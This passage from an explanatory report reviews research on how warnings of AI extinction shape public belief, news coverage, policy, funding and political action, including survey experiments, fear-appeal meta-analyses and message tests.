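In the first round, participants saw counterarguments like this one. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. The researchers then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points.

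The evidence for the reversal is thin. The first round was very small, and the researchers compared separate rounds instead of randomly deciding who would see a counterargument. A fall in people's estimates could also be reasonable. Somebody who has only heard about killer robots from films has a good reason to lower her estimate when she learns that there is a serious counterargument.

One of the eleven texts was a dummy. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might come to play a large part in making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, yet it was the third worst at raising their estimates, so the ratings were a poor guide to which texts raised estimates. With only about 45 people per text in the main round, these rankings could easily have come out differently.

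The least effective text reported that experts give a substantial chance of extinction, such as 5%. This may be because the average participant started at 24%, so the experts' figure was a reason to lower their estimate. Arguments about human affairs getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change, raised estimates more than arguments about hostile machines. If a larger study confirmed that result, it would count against the theory that people fear AI because they imagine the Terminator.

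The starting estimates also show that people don't hold these numbers firmly. Participants who answered by clicking on a range gave much lower estimates than those who used other methods, perhaps because the buttons included options below 1% and from 1% to 5%. One participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness, then cut an estimate of 26% to zero. The average change of 1.3% is small compared with this much noise.

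### What a better experiment would need

All these experiments with text measured opinions within minutes of the reading. The 2020 survey could show whether any effect lasted, because the 1,205 people who answered again after six months had all been randomly assigned a text and a set of pictures in March. Probably very little of the effect remained, since the text was only a single sentence.

Repeated exposure is harder to study. Someone who sees an alarming headline every day for a year might become steadily more worried, or might get used to the headlines. Researchers in Zurich have tested headlines about extinction, mainly to see whether they reduce concern about present harms. Others have ranked warnings by how persuasive people find them, but neither kind of study recreates a year of news.

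In at least one study, psychologists showed people either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film, and questioned them again two weeks later. The robot film gave viewers a clearer idea of what such robots are, which was indirectly linked to greater willingness to buy or use one. These results still held at the two-week follow-up. The study did not test a film that sets out to frighten its audience, such as *The Terminator*.

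A better experiment would randomly assign people to four groups. Over a month, one group would watch several frightening films about AI, and another would watch equally tense films about something else, to separate fear of AI from the after-effects of any thriller. A third would read careful arguments about the risk together with the best replies, and the fourth would get nothing. The researchers would measure concern, perceived likelihood and salience separately, and again after six months.

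A study of a month of films would need about 1,700 people per group at the end to detect an effect as small as the alarming sentence seemed to have in 2020. If 38% dropped out, as they did between the two rounds of that survey, the researchers would need to start with about 11,000 people in total. They might reasonably use a smaller sample, since a month of films ought to have a larger effect than one sentence, and it would also be useful to learn if it didn't.

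## Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

People who call talk of extinction a distraction may mean that it makes ordinary readers worry less about biased software or deepfakes, that it crowds other stories out of the news, or that it diverts money and lawmakers' time. The largest experiments on readers found no consistent sign of the first effect. The evidence on the other effects is more indirect, and many critics care most about them.

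Distraction can affect news coverage, public concern or policy without affecting all three. Suppose a reporter spends June writing about extinction and drops a story about a benefits agency whose software wrongly cuts off claimants. Her readers would still tell a pollster they are as worried about biased software as ever, but they wouldn't have heard about this agency, and no minister would feel pressure to fix the problem. The public could also lose interest in bias while a parliament passes a strict law against it, because civil servants drafted the bill years earlier.

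### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they could not choose them later to fit the results.

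In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A comparison group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in content.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. For the capability question, used in Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this wording might mix up how likely a problem was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions. The table shows how the ratings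 changed among people who read the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
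| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising ratings by 6% or 7% of the length of the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about half that percentage and could be due to chance.

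Six of the seven changes for present harms were upward. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what distraction would produce. A frightening headline may make people more suspicious of AI in general. The later rises were too uncertain to confirm this, but they don't support the idea that hearing about one danger makes people stop believing in another.

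Participants in Study 3 consistently thought that present harms were more likely than catastrophe and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because human extinction would be worse than a present harm such as job loss. Some people may have used the impact scale to rate how seriously they took a danger overall, including whether they believed it was real.

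Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as being about concern, but these three questions measure beliefs about how likely and how serious the dangers are, not how worried people are.

### The result that fits worst

In Study 2, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, as critics would predict. The evidence looked strong until Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The adjustment raised the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the headlines had no effect, from below 0.005 to 0.051.

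The adjustment matters because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If none of the effects were real and every p-value below 0.05 counted as a discovery, they should expect three or four false discoveries (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 97%. Someone searching the results for a sign of distraction would therefore probably find one even if there was no real effect.

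Still, the p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, and that cut-off is a convention, so the miss is a weak reason to doubt the fall. A better reason is that in Study 3 the rating rose by 0.11 points instead of falling. The p-value for that rise implies a margin of error of about 0.29, so the true change was probably between a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.40.

That makes a fall of 0.42 implausible, but a small fall is still possible. Study 3 had more participants overall, but its estimate of this effect was apparently not much more precise than Study 2's. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a scale nine points long, which is small enough to be due to chance.

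If concern about present harms does fall slightly, contrast may explain it. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might think job losses less terrible by comparison, but no less likely. In Study 2, the perceived likelihood of present harms rose, though not reliably. Critics could fairly say that this contrast is part of what they fear, because a politician who sees job losses as minor next to extinction has a reason to deal with them later.

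### What five headlines cannot show

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take surveys. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but paid survey-takers may not react like everyone else. Participants also read only five headlines, while critics worry about the effects of years of coverage.

The comparison group read nothing, so the experiments show what happens when people read about extinction in addition to what they already know. But a newspaper may run a story about extinction instead of one about bias. In that case, the more relevant comparison would be between people who read about extinction and people who read about present harms.

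Ratings also let people avoid choosing between risks. A woman can give deepfakes and extinction nine out of ten each, but if she has £50 to donate, or one question to ask a candidate, she has to choose between them. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 did rank the outcomes, but the paper's main text reports only the ratings. Hoes's summary is suitably modest in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

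A study could settle the matter for individuals by following the same people for several months. Some would get regular news about extinction, some about present harms, and some about neither. At the end, they would all divide real money among a charity that helps victims of deepfakes, one that works on keeping AI under control, and one unrelated to AI. The last option is important because new concern about extinction might take money from hospitals or the climate instead of from other work on AI.

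### Worry and attention in the pandemic

Psychologists have a more general version of the distraction hypothesis, the "finite pool of worry", which is the idea that people have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, used the arrival of Covid as a natural experiment, since it gave people a new worry for reasons unrelated to the climate. They also tested whether people have a finite pool of attention.

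In the United States, Italy and China, people paid less attention to climate change as Covid took hold, but they did not worry about it less, according to *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021) drew on interviews with a British panel of 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little evidence that their concern about the climate had diminished.

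If AI works the same way, Hoes and Gilardi could be right about what people believe while the critics are right about what people read, search for and discuss. But the comparison is loose, because Covid and climate change are separate problems, while extinction and biased software are both concerns about AI. A reader alarmed about one might well start reading about the other.

### How much of the news is about extinction

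Extinction accounts for a small part of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned some harm from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 50.6% mentioned risks to society, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, 13.0% discrimination, and 7.24% existential risks. Environmental damage, another of the critics' concerns, appeared in 1.86%.

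In the worst case for critics, if every article that mentioned existential risk replaced one about a present harm, readers would have missed about seven articles on present harms for every 100 that newspapers published about AI's harms. This upper limit is rough because a language model sorted the articles, and it put about 15% of a test sample into a clearly wrong category. The count also ignores prominence and timing. Seven front-page stories could matter more than 50 inside the paper, especially if they all came out while ministers were deciding what to do.

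Some readers see more of these stories than others, since existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found a related difference in the United States. When right-leaning outlets wrote about failures of AI safety, they concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote about problems such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. The paper used the same news database and period as the study that produced the percentages, so it isn't independent confirmation.

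Other studies find that journalists write mostly about the present. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, report that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI and found a growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. With so few articles, a few prolific writers could have produced that trend.

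Coverage of AI's dangers has also grown overall, which makes it less likely that talk of extinction has displaced coverage of present harms. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles with at least one expression of danger, such as a warning, rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's launch to 44.8% after it. But journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which ones. Readers of such articles learn that AI is dangerous, but they can't tell whether to be careful with a chatbot or write to a politician about superintelligence.

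In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues say that much English-language coverage amplified the story of catastrophe throughout 2023. That may be true, and an average over almost three years would hide it. However, they reviewed 167 academic papers about AI's harms and did not count news articles.

Researchers could test for displacement by counting stories about present harms in the same newspapers before and after an unexpected warning, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. They would have to account for other news and repeat the count for several warnings. If the number of stories fell each time, that would be good evidence for the critics.

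### Governments and lawmakers

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues mainly criticize governments. They say the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and a parallel G7 process put speculative catastrophes first, leaving a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers had already documented. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk did deal with subjects related to existential risk.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers. Climate summits, for example, address warming rather than local air pollution. This is a fair defence of the summit's agenda if governments deal with the other harms at home.

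American governments were mostly addressing AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that AI laws in other states up to September 2024 mostly dealt with privacy, deepfakes, transparency and discrimination, and did not address any existential threat.

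*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes two American state laws from 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents quickly, within 24 hours in California if lives are in imminent danger. Warnings of catastrophe can lead to laws, but it is unknown whether legislators would otherwise have spent that time on biased software.

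Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give the critics' answer, arguing that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy. They mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning to the European Parliament in 2023. Her speech shows that the warning reached a powerful politician, but not that she neglected anything because of it. They also say that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen is an odd example, since he dismisses the fear as a moral panic. President Trump called it a hoax in September 2026.

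Present harms may get too little attention for reasons other than talk of extinction. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so the senators did discuss present harms. But Leach argues that participants' accounts of AI helped make some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. In *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state committees on AI, optimism seems to draw more attention away from present harms than doom does. The committees discussed the benefits of AI for government services in 83% of states and the risks in 58%. For farming, they mentioned benefits but no risks.

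*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments and found that lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what members said about threats. This is limited evidence on whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, because nobody would expect extinction to dominate debates about work.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said he had already stopped believing it, both about individual opinions and about the campaigns that influence policy. He thought people in AI safety and people in AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

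Researchers could test the claim about lawmaking by comparing states that debated a bill on catastrophic risk with similar states that did not. They would count the hearings, staff and new laws each state devoted to present harms before and after the debate. If the states that debated such a bill fell behind the others on these measures, distraction would be a reasonable explanation, though those states might also have differed in other ways.

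### Research money

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the claim that talk of extinction brings investment to AI companies. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept some trade-offs. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the group is not neutral in this dispute.

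They also cite continued funding for organisations that work on present harms. For example, in 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

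This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but foundations take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings. Growth in funding also doesn't rule out distraction. Suppose funders raise spending on present harms from $10 million to $15 million, and spending on existential risk from $10 million to $45 million. Work on present harms gains $5 million, but its share falls from half to a quarter. Whether it has lost anything depends on what the funders would otherwise have done with the new money.

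Researchers compete for grants, jobs and students. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics, so if funders moved money from ethics to safety, few ethics researchers would be likely to switch fields. But this separation does not show that funders have done so, and both groups complain of having too little money.

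*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. Foundations could help answer them by publishing which budgets their grants for work on existential risk came from. If a foundation paid for that work by cutting its malaria budget, the loss would fall on people at risk of malaria rather than on groups that campaign against biased software.

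## Does fear lead people to act?

Campaigners who warn about AI usually want people to act, for example by signing a petition, joining a march or changing their vote. Research on health campaigns suggests that fear can help, especially when the message also describes an effective response that people can manage. Warnings of extinction seldom include such a response. In one poll, more than half of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity, but a London march in February 2026, which its organisers called the largest protest yet about AI safety, drew about 300 people. Campaigns against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, have attracted far more support.

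### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a danger they face. The best-known theory of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. According to Witte, people first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. They lose interest if it seems trivial, but if it frightens them, they go on to consider efficacy, meaning whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out.

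*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that frightened people try to control the danger if they see a good response to it, such as getting vaccinated. If they see none, they try to control their fear instead by avoiding the subject, playing the danger down or rejecting the message.

Suppose two families live below a cracked dam. One gets a leaflet with the likely death toll, a map of the way to high ground and a description of the warning siren. The other gets an equally accurate leaflet with only the death toll. The second family may decide that engineers always exaggerate and throw the leaflet away. If Witte is right, someone who laughs off a warning about AI may, like the second family, have found it frightening and seen nothing to do about it.

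### Evidence from health campaigns

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 separate samples, totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The researchers averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, measured in standard deviations (d).

| Fear appeals | Samples | Average effect (d) |
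|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommending a single act | 82 | 0.43 |
| Recommending repeated behaviour | 166 | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.29 is modest, though still useful to a health service that can reach millions of people.

Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they told people that the recommended action would work or that they could manage it. Messages without such a statement still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. This is evidence against the strongest version of Witte's theory, in which frightening people without reassuring them does harm.

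This finding is less reassuring for people who warn about AI than it looks. When a message about seat belts leaves out a statement about efficacy, the audience doesn't feel helpless, because most people already know that they can wear one. With AI, many people start out believing that they have no influence, as most respondents to the 2019 British survey did. A few experiments in the meta-analysis varied efficacy directly, so they are more relevant to AI. In a 1966 experiment by Chu, the effect of fear rose from 0.36 with low efficacy to 0.52 with medium and 1.71 with high. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, fear had no effect with low efficacy (−0.01) and a large one with high efficacy (0.81). Most of the other experiments found smaller differences, though a few found differences as large.

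Making a message more frightening may not help either. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (−0.05), although the margin of error was nearly ±0.3.

The evidence is stronger for opinions than for actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening material did not affect how many people got the tetanus vaccine. Health organisations disagree about using fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, and the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

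### Why a letter is unlike a vaccine

Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health. Tannenbaum and colleagues detected no difference between these and the others, but a warning about AI differs from most health advice in that no single act by the listener removes the danger.

Suppose a woman has a 5% chance of dying from a disease, and a vaccine would halve it. Getting vaccinated lowers her risk by 2.5 percentage points. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, a treaty would halve it, and her letter to a politician has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the treaty goes ahead. The letter lowers her own risk of death by 1 in 40 million, which is too little to justify the effort for her own sake. But it lowers the risk by the same amount for each of eight billion people, so it saves 200 lives on average.

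On these invented figures, writing the letter does far more good than keeping the appointment, but it does almost nothing for the woman's own safety. An appeal to self-preservation therefore suits a vaccine but is a poor way to persuade people to write letters. To write one, she has to care about other people and believe that many small contributions add up. She also has to trust that the treaty is the right remedy, which is disputed even among experts who agree about the danger.

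### The case for starting with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take the risk of extinction seriously but think campaigners should lead with everyday harms. They argue that politicians will not stand up to the technology industry unless voters rank AI as an important issue, and that years of warnings about extinction have not persuaded voters to do so.

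They give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic. Finally, nobody has lived through an AI takeover, whereas any parent can imagine losing a child. As evidence that such stories are powerful, they cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot. However, Google shows searches relative to the chart's peak, so "near zero" means only that earlier interest was small by comparison.

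The researchers also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a film that succeeded in making the public care about an issue. They explain that the film was not abstract to viewers because many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be right, but the film also confronted viewers with their own deaths. If it moved them anyway, abstractness is probably a bigger obstacle to making people care than reminders of death are.

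Trippenbach and colleagues, like some others, think the same measures can deal with both present harms and catastrophe. They hope that outrage about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, but accept that it could instead lead to age limits on chatbots. The argument is weaker for jobs, because voters who fear unemployment are more likely to demand retraining or a tax on robots, and neither would help a government find out whether a new model is safe.

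### How people ranked 18 messages

In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling.

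Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and extinction came last. The paper's abstract says extinction was the worst theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth in the results for people aged 18 to 24.

A simple way to score such choices is to subtract the number of times people picked a message as the least compelling from the number of times they picked it as the most compelling, then divide by how often they saw it. A message that people picked as best 30 times and worst 10 times in 100 showings would score:

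(30 − 10) ÷ 100 = +0.20

In every question, one message wins and one loses, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores average zero. Some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive. The scores might not change even if every message became twice as convincing.

The test therefore shows which messages people preferred, but not whether the lowest-ranked one is worse than no message. Suppose four messages would lead 12, 10, 9 and 6 of every 1,000 readers to sign a petition, and 2 of every 1,000 people would sign without reading any message. The lowest-ranked message would still triple the number of signatures.

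An average score can also hide a committed minority. If people picked a message about extinction as best 10 times and worst 50 times in 100 showings, it would score −0.40. But a march needs only a few hundred people, and if those who chose the message as best were much readier to march than everyone else, it could draw more marchers than a message that scored +0.20.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking of these sentences is probably reliable, but three sentences are very few to represent a theme. One line about mental health, in which an AI therapist made someone "doubt what's even real", did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero. Extinction might also have scored higher with better sentences.

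Frightening messages about work, the winning theme, might lead people to retrain rather than take political action. People in the researchers' focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to their own jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

Trippenbach and colleagues base their claim about death on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their mortality protect themselves by bolstering their self-esteem and clinging to what they already believe. On this view, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention and then makes them reject the message.

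A large attempt to reproduce one of the theory's classic results failed. In the 1994 original, Americans who had thought about their own deaths more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated the experiment in 21 American laboratories with 2,220 participants. Some laboratories followed a procedure that Klein's team had developed with advice from several of the original researchers, and the others designed their own. Neither group found the effect.

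Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff say this doesn't prove the effect is unreal. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and at least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then. But if the election does explain the result, the effect would still be a poor basis for political campaigning, because it would disappear around elections.

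Researchers also disagree about the rest of the evidence. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review by Chen and colleagues of at least 643 studies, concludes that some of the effects are real but many may be spurious. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) examined the same data and found no credible evidence for the theory. In a study of 3,447 people in 11 countries, Rife et al. (2025) replicated a different finding, that researchers can prompt people to think about death. A warning about extinction presumably does this too, but it doesn't follow that people then become defensive.

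The health campaigns test the theory more directly, because some of the messages mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for three predictions they drew from the theory, though one comparison in their figures weakly favours it. When researchers measured the results on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. The gap of 0.18 is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 0.15. But the messages differed in other ways, and those that mentioned death did much better when researchers waited between one and 14 days, though this result comes from only five samples. Even on the same day, mentioning death seems to have weakened the messages without reversing their effect.

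In the test of 18 messages, the theme of weapons of mass destruction outranked extinction. This is another difficulty for the theory, because such weapons bring death to mind at least as vividly as a superintelligence does. People may have found it easier to picture a bomb than an AI takeover.

### A march and 41 ballot measures

PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, held the London march on 28 February 2026. According to SmarterArticles, it went through King's Cross from OpenAI's office, past the offices of Google DeepMind and Meta. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last." The crowd was equal to about one in 30,000 Londoners.

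SmarterArticles contrasts this turnout with an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The contrast is striking but rough, because it compares British marchers with American poll respondents, and most people never march for anything. The blog also says that "nothing happened" after the insiders' warnings of September 2026. The march isn't evidence for that claim, because it took place more than six months before the warnings.

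Americans have been much more active against data centres. The research firm Data Center Watch counted 833 active opposition groups at the end of March 2026, up from 396 three months before (Fortune, 2026). In those three months, developers delayed or cancelled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14% (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026). On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states.

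Voting takes less effort than marching, especially for someone already at the polling station to choose a governor. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opposition is strong. The growth in opposition groups is better evidence of commitment, because running one takes up people's free time.

These voters were not necessarily afraid of AI or in favour of a treaty on superintelligence. Many opponents of data centres worry about electricity bills. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, complained that the cost falls on "the consumers of the utility" and not on the developer.

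### Why worried people stay at home

Low salience explains part of the gap between worry and action. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which employs two of the message test's authors, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People have limited time, so someone who worries about all of these may never act on AI. Gallup's March 2026 list of American worries, which SmarterArticles also cites, is not evidence of low salience, because Gallup asked only about 16 subjects it had chosen and AI was not among them. The Chapman survey that spring did ask about AI, and several fears about it ranked high.

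Fatalism is a different obstacle. Fatalistic people may think about AI every day and still not act. Telling them again how dangerous it is will not help, and Witte's theory predicts that it could make them stop listening. They would need evidence that governments can control a technology, such as the agreement that phased out the gases damaging the ozone layer. Other people may think that governments could control AI but that one more marcher makes no difference, and they need to know that enough others are coming.

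Opponents of data centres can act locally. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) describes a planned vote in Janesville, Wisconsin, on adding hurdles to a project at a former General Motors plant. Residents know the site, the vote has a date, and a majority can make the project harder to build. People can feel quite able to influence a single project like this even if they feel powerless over AI in general.

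In this respect, banning a local data centre is more like getting vaccinated than writing to a politician about extinction, because it can protect the town from noise and demands on its water supply. It is a weak response to the risk of extinction, because the developer may build somewhere else. Campaigners who want a worldwide halt therefore can't assume that copying these local campaigns would achieve it.

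The votes also don't show whether having a target nearby matters more than having the harm nearby, since data centres involve both. A local vote on something that affected only people elsewhere would be a better comparison, but there are few examples.

### Politicians, petitions and polarisation

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested whether political statements about AI lead people to act in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three versions of a statement by a fictional politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. The optimistic version promised new jobs and support for the technology, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. A comparison group read no statement.

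In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions. The table shows the other groups' differences from these figures in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No detectable change |

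The pessimistic statement made people want more from politicians without making them more willing to act themselves. The paper's title says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", but that applies to the other two statements. The pessimistic one apparently didn't reduce it. All three ended with the politician promising to act, which might have made a petition seem less necessary.

Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows only intentions. The ranking of 18 messages is also based on what people say would move them, so it may be just as poor a guide to what they would do.

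Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, and the differences in their views on policy had disappeared. Much had happened in between, including Trump's election and the fall of the German government, but the effect of a single statement would probably have faded anyway.

The experiment suggests why AI had not divided voters as immigration has. The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. Pessimistic readers became less worried about job losses after the optimistic statement, and optimistic readers became more worried after the pessimistic one. The balanced petition received 52% of the real signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. A politician would struggle to use AI to rally supporters against the other side. Parties also don't know whose side to take, because it is unclear who will gain or lose from AI.

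A fictional politician can't show what happens when real party leaders take sides, as Trump did when he called the fear of extinction a hoax. Data centres were already a national political issue by then. Opposition to them had changed the midterm campaign and led Trump to defend the industry, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, August 2026). But this opposition is common in both parties. The Week's *The data center backlash* cites a Gallup poll in which 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans did not want a data centre in their area, so a candidate from either party could oppose one without upsetting most of their own voters.

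## Whose warnings people believe

Battiston and colleagues tested statements by a fictional politician with no reputation, but audiences can judge the record and motives of people who give real warnings. In September 2026, those warnings came mainly from people who build AI. About half of Americans thought the industry leaders giving them were sincere, although nearly three-quarters had little or no trust in those leaders. In focus groups that summer, conservatives doubted executives' predictions but were more impressed by an account of something AI had already done.

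### Five days in September

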